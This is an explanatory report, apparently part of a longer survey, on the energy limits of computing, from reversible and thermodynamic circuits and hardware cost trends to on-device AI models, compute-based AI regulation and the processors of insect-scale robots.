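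The resonator's own losses limit the recovery factor. If it loses 5% of the energy that passes through it in each cycle, the recovery factor can't exceed 20, however gradual the ramps are. The ramps also have to reach every part of the chip, and long wires distort and weaken them. Designers can't use the amplifiers that normally strengthen a clock signal, because those would waste energy. Vaire wants its next chips to run at one gigahertz. Doubling the speed would by itself double the energy lost in the ramps, so the company has to improve the rest of the design considerably to raise the recovery factor as well.

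Slowing an operation reduces its energy loss only up to a point, because current has more time to leak. If the operation takes time T, the loss from charging is proportional to 1/T and the loss from leakage is proportional to T, so the total is lowest when the two losses are equal.

For the 1-femtofarad circuit, the energy lost depends heavily on the type of transistor. With a fast flat transistor that leaks 10⁻⁸ amperes, the best ramp lasts about 0.8 nanoseconds and loses 12 attojoules, a twentieth of the loss from abrupt charging. A low-leakage FinFET that leaks 2 × 10⁻¹³ amperes allows a ramp of about 190 nanoseconds, which loses only 0.05 attojoules. This is 4,700 times less than abrupt charging, a gain of the size Vaire is aiming for, but such a slow ramp would limit the clock to about three megahertz.

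These figures include only the leakage of one transistor during the ramp, so a complete circuit would do worse. Designers can reduce leakage in Frank's circuits by raising the threshold voltage. This slows the transistors, but the lost speed matters less in a circuit that already runs slowly.

### Computing with thermal noise

Thermodynamic computing instead uses random thermal motion as part of the calculation. Suppose noise makes a circuit's voltage x fluctuate around zero, while the components pull it back like a spring with stiffness s. Once the circuit settles, the average of x² is kT/s. If s is 4 instead of 1, this average is a quarter as large, so measuring it gives 1 divided by 4.

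The same physics can solve much larger problems. If many voltages affect one another, the stiffnesses form a matrix, or grid of numbers, and the correlations between the fluctuating voltages give its inverse. A digital computer needs roughly a billion multiplications to invert a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. Researchers have also proposed such hardware for producing random samples and for generative AI.

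Thermodynamic computing is much better suited to rough answers than to exact ones, because its answers become accurate only after many measurements. With N independent samples, the average of x² is typically off by a fraction √(2/N) of its true value. Reaching the resolution of a 4-bit number, one part in 16, takes about 500 samples, while 16-bit resolution, one part in 65,000, takes more than 8 billion.

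Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, derived a limit on this trade-off. The computer first changes the stiffnesses from their starting values to those of the problem, and then takes measurements. If Q is the share of the total time it spends measuring, the limit is

energy lost × total time × (1 − Q) ≥ a constant.

The constant depends on the temperature, the friction in the hardware, and how far the pattern of fluctuations has to change. If the total time is fixed, the mean squared error is proportional to 1/Q. Raising Q from 90% to 99% reduces this error by only 9%, but it leaves a tenth as much time for changing the stiffnesses, which raises the minimum energy loss tenfold.

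An operator would have to know the final pattern of fluctuations to reach the limit exactly, but that pattern is the answer to the problem. Rolandi and colleagues therefore designed methods that work without it and come close to the limit for matrix inversion. These methods waste less energy than the usual one, in which the operator changes the stiffnesses suddenly and waits for the circuit to settle.

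Their limit does not include the energy used for measurement. A real machine would need amplifiers to read the voltages and digital circuits to average them, and over billions of samples this extra hardware could easily use more energy than the noisy circuit.

### Passing the CMOS floor and the Landauer limit

Adiabatic circuits built from ordinary CMOS transistors can use less energy than the estimated CMOS floor, because that estimate assumes that every switch loses its stored energy. At 8 bits, Nvidia's Rubin uses about 150 times as much energy as the floor. A reversible chip with Rubin's capacitances and voltage would need a recovery factor above 150 to get below the floor, and an even higher one to make up for its extra circuits. Sandia National Laboratories (2023) concluded that CMOS could improve by orders of magnitude beyond conventional logic, but only by combining adiabatic switching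 with reversible computing.

How soon anyone will need energy-recovering computing depends on where ordinary chips stop improving. Frank thinks they will stop at about 500 electronvolts, or 80 attojoules, per bit of logic. He starts from a minimum of about one electronvolt for the gate of the smallest reliable transistor. Real circuits need about 500 times as much, because they use wider transistors for speed and each bit must drive several transistors and the wires between them. The estimate by Ho and colleagues works out to only about 4 electronvolts per switch, including its wire. Frank's estimate is probably too high for AI chips, since the largest part of his factor of 500 comes from making transistors 10 to 20 times wider for speed, and a highly parallel chip could give up some of that speed.

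A device that erases a bit, such as the superconducting vortex memory, can approach the Landauer limit but cannot go below it on average, however well it recovers energy. Only logically reversible steps can use less, and one such operation on a single bit released 0.01 kT.

A complete reversible chip is still far from getting below the Landauer limit. In the example with low-leakage transistors, the best ramp loses 18 times the limit, and getting below it would require cutting leakage by another factor of about 330. Frank expects reversible technology to eventually lose far less than kT per operation, but Ice River's adder lost most of its energy in every cycle.

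Thermodynamic computing could go below the CMOS energy floor for problems that tolerate error, because it replaces many digital operations with one physical process. In principle, running that process more slowly can also reduce the energy it loses towards zero, with no minimum of kT ln 2 per arithmetic operation. The Landauer limit still applies whenever the machine stores a measurement digitally and later overwrites it.

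## How supercomputer power reaches ordinary devices

In his 1991 essay *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted that computers would spread through everyday surroundings until people stopped noticing them. He called this ubiquitous computing, and imagined a room with a hundred or more "tabs" the size of a sticky note, ten or twenty "pads" the size of a sheet of paper, and one or two wall-sized boards, all on one network. He compared this to the spread of electric motors. An early factory had a single engine that drove every machine, while a modern car has dozens of small motors that its driver never thinks about.

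Weiser was right about how common computers would become, since cars, kitchen appliances and even light bulbs now contain processors. He expected people to pick up any nearby pad like scrap paper, but most people instead carry one personal phone that takes up much of their attention. The heaviest computing has also moved into data centres, which resemble the single engine that once drove a whole factory more than the many small motors in a car.

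### From the top of the list to the desk

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. The leader on the first list, in June 1993, performed 59.7 billion FLOP/s (Simon, *Exponential Technologies*, 2025). The current leader, a Chinese machine called LineShine, performs 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026), which makes it 37 million times as fast.

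The table pairs leading machines of the past with ordinary devices that matched them. The Cray-1 is older than the list. The speeds of the CM-5 and ASCI Red were measured, while the others are theoretical peaks, which makes the devices look somewhat faster by comparison.

| Leading machine | Speed, FLOP/s | Device that matched it | Speed, FLOP/s | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.1 trillion | Nvidia GTX Titan, a $1,000 graphics card, 2013 | 1.3 trillion | 16 years |
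| CM-5, 1993 | 60 billion | Intel Core i7-2600K, a $317 desktop processor, 2011 | 109 billion | 18 years |
| CM-5, 1993 | 60 billion | iPhone 12, main processor, 2020 | about 96 billion | 27 years |
| Cray-1, 1976 | 160 million | Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a $5 circuit board, 2024 | about 300 million, at 32 bits | 48 years |

The last row is generous to the Pico 2, which is still slower than the Cray-1 at 64 bits.

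In 2008 Roadrunner became the first supercomputer on the TOP500 list to exceed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Desktop computers are overdue to match that speed, but eighteen years later no graphics card comes near it in 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090 of 2025, reaches 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, barely more than the GTX Titan did twelve years earlier. Games don't need 64-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia leaves out most of the circuits for it.

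Supercomputers are also improving more slowly. The fastest machine's speed doubled about every 13 months from 1993 to 2008 and every 17 months from 2008 to 2022, but the latest doubling took four years. Progress at the bottom of the list has slowed too. The 500th machine took about eight years to pass the 1993 leader. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the 500th machine of November 2026 performs 2.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is only slightly faster than the leader of 2010, 16 years earlier.

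The slowdown is partly due to a change in what people are building. Only 27 machines on the latest list are new, the fewest ever. 翁 reports that the organisers think growth has moved to "AI factories", data centres that mostly never appear on the list.

### Correcting for precision

A rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips performs 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 4 bits, a higher figure than that of LineShine, a supercomputer that fills a national computing centre. At 64 bits, the rack performs only 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, too few to make the TOP500 list of supercomputers.

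Epoch AI corrects for differences in precision by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in its operands. This linear correction is mild, because the size of a multiplication circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. The table applies several corrections to the RTX 5090, which peaks at about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits.

| Basis of comparison | RTX 5090 compared with Roadrunner |
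|---|---|
| 4-bit speed against 64-bit speed, uncorrected | 1.6 times as fast |
| Speed multiplied by bits | 10 times slower |
| Speed multiplied by bits squared | 160 times slower |
| Both machines at 64 bits | 630 times slower |

Only the last row applies to a climate simulation that needs 64 bits. For an AI model that tolerates 4 bits, the first row is a better guide, because Roadrunner had no circuits for such short numbers and ran only about twice as fast at 32 bits as at 64. By that narrow measure, a desktop card matched Roadrunner's speed within 17 years, but the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with Roadrunner's 100 terabytes or so.

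### Cheaper arithmetic, dearer memory

The cost of AI arithmetic is still falling. Epoch AI finds that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The prices include Nvidia's large profit margin, so they may not reflect changes in what the chips cost to make.

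These figures use the mild correction for precision, so part of the gain comes from using shorter numbers. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance by this measure, or 37 times as much per dollar. At 64 bits the GB300 performs only about 1.3 trillion operations per second, compared with the P100's 5.3 trillion, so a dollar buys roughly a twentieth as much. Rubin, at 33 trillion, has recovered much of this loss. The trend is also weak evidence about phones. Even a longer series, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), covers only GPUs used to train major AI models.

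Memory prices began to climb steeply in the second half of 2025. In 2026, contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which estimates a further rise of about 20% in the fourth. The research firm TrendForce forecasts 10 to 15% for the fourth quarter, as EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports. With either figure, DRAM would cost nearly three times as much at the end of 2026 as in the first quarter.

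Memory makers are moving production to AI servers, where profits are higher, leaving ordinary devices with what remains. This shift has little to do with physical limits. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that phone makers are cutting production as memory costs rise, and that the supply of PC memory may shrink in 2027.

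TrendForce expects memory price rises to slow in 2027. Its forecasts for the year add up to a further increase of 8 to 31% in DRAM prices, most of it in the first half. It expects flash prices, which rose by 15 to 20% in the last quarter of 2026, to start falling by the second quarter of 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). DRAM prices could rise more than forecast. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% over the next two or three quarters.

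### AI models on phones, laptops and gaming cards

Expensive memory matters because a device's memory, more than its arithmetic speed, limits which AI models it can run. A language model consists of billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the device has to hold all of them. When stored at about 4 bits, each parameter takes 0.54 bytes, including some overhead. Epoch AI calculates that an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. The parameters fill about 22 of the device's 32 gigabytes, and most of the rest holds the model's record of the text it is processing. With long texts, that record more than doubles in size, which lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

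Memory also limits speed, because an ordinary model has to read every parameter once for each token it produces. The table assumes that a phone or laptop can use half its memory for the parameters.

| Device | Memory | Largest model, parameters | Memory speed, gigabytes per second | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 gigabytes | 11 billion | 77 | 13 |
| Good laptop | 32 gigabytes | 30 billion | 137 | 9 |
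| RTX 5090 | 32 gigabytes | 40 billion | 1,792 | 83 |

At 13 tokens per second, the phone would perform about 0.3 trillion operations per second. The AI circuits in recent phones can perform tens of trillions, so they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Designers partly avoid this problem with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, so it can run about ten times as fast as an ordinary model of its size, though it still needs enough memory to hold all 35 billion.

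In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming card trailed the best models anywhere by 6 to 12 months. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. More recent scores point to a similar delay. On Epoch AI's overall index of ability, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 in February 2026, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro eleven months earlier. Both scores have margins of error of several points, which could shift the estimate by months. The Qwen score is also for the version that Alibaba hosts, and compressing the model to 4 bits to fit on a gaming card would probably make it slightly worse.

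The real lag may be longer because, as Epoch AI warns, developers of small models often tune them for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Open models, which anyone can download, include nearly all the models people run at home.

Phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o, released 23 months earlier. The claim is based on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare on other abilities. Tunguz also describes a 450-fold reduction in size, which would mean GPT-4o has 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has never published its size.

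### How much of the gain comes from hardware

Better hardware explains only a small part of this progress. The largest model that fits on Nvidia's best gaming card grew from 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 in 2022 to 40 billion on the RTX 5090 in 2025, or by about 17% a year.

Models of a given size improved far more. In Epoch AI's data, Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, answered 36% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly in June 2024. In July 2025, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters answered 71% correctly. By August 2025, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B had reached 61% with 4 billion. Hunyuan-4B thus beat Gemma 2 after 14 months with less than a sixth of the parameters, which suggests that better training methods are worth at least a fivefold increase in size per year. By that estimate, the newer card's larger memory accounts for about a tenth of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.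 Tuning for the test probably exaggerates the share due to training methods.

The result is similar for training costs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. A dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. Together, these cut the cost of training about ninefold a year, with hardware contributing a little under a fifth of the drop on a logarithmic scale. The cost of using AI is falling at a comparable pace. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of achieving a given test result drops by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, though some of that comes from competition between sellers.

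The two shares are hard to separate completely. Many small models are trained on the outputs of much larger ones, a method called distillation, so progress on phones depends partly on chips in data centres. Many recent models also generate long chains of reasoning before answering, which is practical only on hardware that produces tokens quickly.

### The largest systems are growing faster

Ordinary devices are improving, but the computing power used to train the biggest AI systems is growing much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Someone who spends the same amount on chips every year gets only 49% more computing power each year. The ratio of training compute to what that fixed budget buys therefore grows by a factor of 3.4 each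 year, or almost 40 in three years.

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Measured as speed multiplied by bits, its capacity is about 170 times LineShine's, or equivalent to that of 3.5 million RTX 5090s. Meta plans a site more than twice as large by January 2028. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by 翁.

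The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the delay in months stays constant. On Epoch AI's index, the best models gained about 6 points a year before September 2024 and have gained 14 points a year since. An eleven-month lag equaled 5 or 6 points at the old pace and equals about 13 now. In the 2025 study, however, models small enough to run on gaming cards were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena while the best models were gaining 80, so by that measure the small models were catching up.

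In *Looking Forward*, Torres expects training to remain concentrated in a few huge data centres while more of the everyday use of models continues to move to laptops, phones and vehicles. Local models respond without a network delay, work offline and keep private data on the device.

### Rules that count chips or training compute

Governments use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which AI models need oversight, partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A 2025 California law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 800 H100 chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

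Critics argue that any fixed compute threshold will become outdated as training a model to a given ability takes less compute. If the requirement keeps falling sixfold a year, an ability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, will take about 5 × 10²² FLOP in three years. One server with eight H100s could do that training in under six months. Epoch AI's estimates already show this trend. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold. In January 2026 it scored 148 on the index. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150 with roughly eleven times the training compute, although that compute estimate is speculative.

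Training compute also doesn't account for part of what makes recent models capable. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that training used to be a good proxy for cost, but no longer is for reasoning models because they do so much of their computing when people use them.

Defenders of thresholds reply that training the most capable model will still take far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a dangerous new ability will probably appear in that model first. Regulators can then examine the ability during the months before models trained with less compute gain it too. They can also raise the threshold so that it covers only the largest projects.

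This reply is convincing for rules meant to give early warning, but it doesn't help with controlling an ability once it has spread. The warning may also be short, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) puts open models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. In one test, the open model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. So far the wider harm is hard to detect. Polls described in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) found no measurable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

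Consumer hardware overtakes limits on individual chips in the same way. In October 2023 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that scored 4,800 or more on a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for Chinese buyers.

Counting chips in bulk is more durable, because a leading training run needs hundreds of thousands of them joined by fast connections. Millions of gaming cards in separate homes could match the arithmetic capacity of Colossus 2, but home internet connections are far too slow for them to train a leading model together. An inspector could therefore still find a large training project by tracking chip shipments and electricity use. These methods would not reveal someone running a 35-billion-parameter model on a single card at home.

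## Computers inside insect-sized robots

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, yet it can take off, fly around obstacles and land on a piece of fruit. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals to each other. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the whole central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings. That system has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science. No robot of similar size comes close to a fly's abilities, for reasons that vary with the robot's size.

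### How much power an insect's brain uses

Biologists can estimate a brain's power use from its oxygen consumption, because an animal releases about 20.4 joules for each millilitre of oxygen it uses. Dissected fruit-fly brains consume about 150 picomoles of oxygen per minute, equivalent to 1.2 microwatts (millionths of a watt). Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, found similar values in ants. One species' 0.114-milligram brain used 1.76 microwatts, while another species' brain, twice as heavy, used 1.64.

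These figures come from brains in a dish, which receive no signals from eyes or wings, so the brain of a flying insect may use more energy. *Direct quantification of the metabolic heat output of individual Drosophila brains* reports measurements from a newer instrument that directly measures the heat from a single live fly brain. The brains of young females used about 10% more energy than those of young males.

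A flying insect uses much more energy to fly than to run its brain. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* gives oxygen consumption rates for blowflies that correspond to about 15 microwatts per milligram of body weight at rest and 170 in flight. If a one-milligram fruit fly used energy at the same rate in flight, its brain would account for less than 1% of the total.

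### A flying robot with its own sensors and processor

*Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot built at MIT. Soft artificial muscles, which contract and relax as a high voltage changes, flap its wings 330 times per second. Earlier flying robots of this size relied on outside cameras to track them and outside computers to steer them. The smallest flying machine that had done all its own sensing and computing was an 18-gram quadcopter.

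The wings use 2.04 watts in hovering flight. The sensors and processor use 120 milliwatts at most, or 6% as much.

| Part | Mass, milligrams | Power, milliwatts |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor, for rotation and acceleration | 14 | 2.5 |
| Laser distance sensor, for height | 13 | 45.4 |
| Optical-flow camera, for sideways speed | 90 | 27.1 |
| Processor | 7 | 44.5 |
| Circuit boards and supports | 120 | none |
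| Whole flight package | 244 | 120 |

The processor runs the control program 480 times per second. The program first estimates the robot's tilt, then its height, and then its sideways speed. Estimating these separately keeps the arithmetic simple, since the height and speed steps only have to multiply 2×2 matrices. The robot can't measure its sideways position directly, so the program adds up its speed over time. Small errors in speed accumulate, and the robot drifts. In a series of flights using only its own sensors, the robot was off position by about 4 centimetres on average.

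In the best-known demonstration, the robot flew 1.2 metres in 30 seconds, avoided obstacles and landed on a sunflower. A person chose the route with a joystick, and a desktop computer did the calculations. The flights with the processor on board were shorter and simpler. In one, the robot hovered for 10 seconds, and in another it flew between two points 30 centimetres apart. The robot got its power through a wire in all the flights, and it had no program for planning a route.

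### Robots smaller than a grain of salt

In December 2025, the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced swimming robots that measure 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025), they cost a penny each and can work for months. A caption in the University of Michigan's *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks* gives only an upper limit on the cost, of a dollar each.

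At this size, moving through water is like moving through tar, and legs would break easily. The robots instead create an electric field that pushes ions in the water. The ions drag the surrounding water along, and the robots move with it at up to one body length per second, or about a metre an hour.

The robot's solar cells provide only about 75 nanowatts (billionths of a watt), a sixteenth of the power a fly's brain uses. They also cover most of the robot, which leaves little room for a processor and memory. The Michigan team cut the computer's power use more than a thousandfold by using circuits that run at very low voltages. They also designed special instructions to make programs shorter. For example, a single instruction controls the propulsion for one movement, which would take many instructions on an ordinary processor. However, such specialized instructions suit only one kind of machine.

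Each robot has a temperature sensor on either side and can detect differences of about a third of a degree Celsius. Its program can steer it towards warmer water or make it report the temperature, using a special instruction that turns the measured value into a pattern of wiggles. Researchers read the wiggles through a microscope. They load programs with pulses of light, and because each robot has its own address, they can give different robots different tasks. The robots respond to temperature without outside control, but only by following simple rules.

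### A mapping chip for small robots

To plan a route, a robot needs a map of the obstacles around it and the free space between them. In June 2026, MIT researchers presented Gleanmer, a chip that builds such a map from depth images, in which each pixel records the distance to a surface. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Gleanmer* that the chip's core uses an average of 4.5 milliwatts to build a map and 5.7 milliwatts to look up points in it. Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots, used 4.7 watts and 2 watts for the same tasks.

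Most of the saving comes from using less memory. Small robots use more energy to access memory than to do arithmetic (Li, Karaman and Sze, 2023, *GMMap*). A conventional 3D map divides space into small cubes and records whether each one contains something. Gleanmer stores the map as Gaussians, smooth blobs that can stretch to fit a surface or an empty region. One long blob can replace many cubes (MIT EECS, *New chip could help tiny robots traverse complex environments*). A map of an office takes only 66 kilobytes.

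The chip also avoids storing whole images. At 16 bits per pixel, a single 640 by 480 image would fill almost all of its 622 kilobytes of memory. Gleanmer reads each image once, groups neighbouring pixels that seem to belong together, turns the groups into blobs and discards the pixels. Older methods load each image several times to adjust the blobs. When the robot sees an object again from another angle, the chip merges the overlapping blobs without going back to the images.

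A robot checking a path has to test many points close together, so the chip looks them up in batches of 16, searching the map once per batch. This also cuts the energy for lookups by about three quarters.

Fu and colleagues tested Gleanmer on recorded scenes, and it can also build maps from a phone's live images, but it has not yet guided a flying robot. Another processor has to calculate the camera's position for each image and send it to Gleanmer. Navion, an earlier MIT chip for drone navigation, used 24 milliwatts in 2018, according to MIT News.

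### Control methods borrowed from insects

Insects may often navigate without a detailed map. One theory is that ants find their way by turning on the spot and walking in the direction that looks most familiar. Robots using similar methods have followed outdoor paths of about 100 metres with about 3 megabytes of memory per kilometre. Like insects, the MIT robot estimates its movement from how fast the scene slides past, using an optical-flow camera.

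Event-driven systems save energy by responding only to changes. An ordinary camera sends every pixel of every frame even if nothing has moved, whereas each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes. Neuromorphic chips apply the same idea to computing. Their artificial neurons exchange brief pulses called spikes, and the chips do most of their work when a neuron fires. Science News' *A new ‘eye’ may radically change how robots see* describes a six-legged robot that recognises its location using a sensor, chip and small AI model based on eyes and brains. The system uses a tenth of the energy of conventional ones and needs less storage than a phone photo.

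The saving depends on how many neurons are firing. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of the fly brain on 12 of Intel's neuromorphic chips. It ran up to 18 times faster than a real brain when few neurons were firing, but almost six times slower when many were. A robot also has to handle periods of heavy firing, which may be when it most needs to respond quickly.

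Engineers can also do the hardest computing in advance. For another MIT flying robot, researchers used a computationally demanding program to plan flips and sharp turns, then trained a small neural network to imitate it (Zewe, 2025, *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot*). With the network in control, the robot did ten somersaults in 11 seconds and stayed within about 5 centimetres of its planned path. The network still ran on an outside computer, although tests suggested that a less precise version might fit on the robot.

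### What these power budgets could buy

The table shows how many operations per second each power budget would allow if all the power went into arithmetic. It uses the H100's efficiency and the estimated CMOS limit, both for 16-bit numbers, and Forethought's much higher ceiling, which is for 8-bit numbers.

| Power budget | H100, 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J | CMOS limit, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J | Forethought's ceiling, 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J |
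|---|---|---|---|
| MIT robot's electronics, 120 milliwatts | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fruit fly's brain, 1.2 microwatts | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| Swimming robot, 75 nanowatts | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹² |

At the H100's efficiency, the flying robot could do almost three times as many operations per second as the fastest supercomputer of 1993, though on 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. The swimming robot could do about 20 times as many as ENIAC.

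*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that simulating only the network of neurons in a fruit fly's brain would take 10⁹ FLOP/s. At the H100's efficiency, the flying robot's power budget would support 170 times that much computation. But to run the simulation on the 1.2 microwatts a fly's brain uses, a chip would need an efficiency of about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, which is 600 times the H100's and almost three times the CMOS limit.

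The same source gives a much higher estimate, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a more detailed simulation. Running it on 1.2 microwatts would require 10²¹ FLOP/J, but at the Landauer limit a joule can erase only about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, so a fly's brain can't be doing that many ordinary, irreversible operations. The higher figure reflects how hard it is for a digital computer to simulate living cells in detail, and is a poor estimate of how much computing a robot needs.

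### Why memory takes most of the budget

The table's figures apply when the numbers are already beside the arithmetic circuits. If a chip had to fetch two new 16-bit numbers from main memory for every operation, using about 160 picojoules per pair, 120 milliwatts would allow only 750 million operations per second. The swimming robot's power would allow about 470 per second. Even raising the efficiency of arithmetic to Forethought's ceiling would hardly increase these figures.

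*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) reports this problem in a simulation of the male fly's whole nervous system on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The program updates each of the 166,700 neurons 10,000 times per second. This takes about 5 billion multiplications per second, which would need only about 3.5 milliwatts at the H100's efficiency. But keeping the neurons' states in a separate memory chip would require moving about 17 gigabytes per second. At 5 picojoules per bit, this would take about 0.7 watts, almost six times the flying robot's whole power budget for electronics. That transfer rate was also nearly seven times the memory connection's maximum.

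Ye therefore had to fit the neurons' states into the chip's own memory, which was slightly too small. A compact code reduced each state from 41 bits to 24. Some neurons connect to thousands of others, so the program stored one short record for each spike instead of one for every connection. This cut traffic to the outside memory, which still held the wiring diagram, by more than half. The chip then took 87 milliseconds on average to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, although it ran slower than real time when simulating the response to bright, sustained light.

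This simulation is still far from an artificial fly. Ye showed the network pictures of handwritten digits, and a separately trained program identified 87% of them from the activity of 554 neurons. The simulation didn't control a body, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how to turn the network's activity into flight.

Route planning has a similar problem with memory. Some robots use a neural network to predict the results of many possible actions before choosing one. Ramkumar, Bharadwaj and Hameed (2026), in *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)*, calculated that this work involves only 0.4 to 16 operations for each byte a chip fetches from memory. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, so it could reach at most about 5% of its peak speed on this work.

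A chip doesn't save much power while it waits for data, either. Ramkumar and colleagues ran the planning program on an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip on a 70-watt board. The board drew 68 watts even though most of its arithmetic circuits were probably idle. They calculate that it used 59 billion times the minimum energy for CMOS, but that minimum includes only one gate for each of the 160 bits in the robot's predicted state and leaves out nearly all the arithmetic needed to make the prediction. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a better chip could save.

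### Power that chips use while doing nothing

Small robots also have to power idle circuits. Gleanmer's figure of under 6 milliwatts excludes the chip's clock generator and the circuits that exchange data with the outside. These use another 38 milliwatts while the chip builds a map and 85 while it looks up points, bringing the totals to about 43 and 91 milliwatts. If the Jetson's figures include such circuits, Gleanmer's advantage shrinks to about 110-fold for building maps and 22-fold for lookups.

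This overhead matters more when a robot needs less computing. In the office scene, Gleanmer's core used about 11 microjoules per image. At ten images per second, the core would need about 0.1 milliwatts if it could switch off completely between images. The surrounding circuits would use more than 300 times as much power unless they could switch off too.

The flying robot's processor has the same kind of waste. The control program uses only about a quarter of one core's time, and the second core is idle. Hsiao and colleagues expect that a voltage regulator weighing less than 5 milligrams would halve the processor's power use, and that slowing its clock and switching off the spare core would save more.

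For the swimming robots, leakage alone could use up the whole 75-nanowatt supply. Twelve fast flat transistors, leaking 6.5 nanowatts each, would exceed it. With low-leakage FinFETs, the supply could cover the leakage of about 580,000 transistors, but would leave no power to switch them. At six transistors per bit, that is enough for about 12 kilobytes of fast memory. This is one reason such a robot needs short programs as well as efficient arithmetic.

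### What limits robots of each size

The MIT robot's main problem is the energy needed for flight. Its wings use 17 times as much power as all its electronics, and a processor that used no power would cut the total by only 2%. The wings use about 1.6 watts per gram of robot, roughly nine times what a blowfly uses in flight, so better artificial muscles would help much more than better chips.

The robot also can't yet carry its own power supply. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams. The wings can lift about 2.4 grams, and accurate flight requires 1.3 times as much lift as weight, so the robot can weigh at most about 1.8 grams, only about half a gram more than it weighs now. The researchers expect that a robot 15 to 35% larger could carry the extra load.

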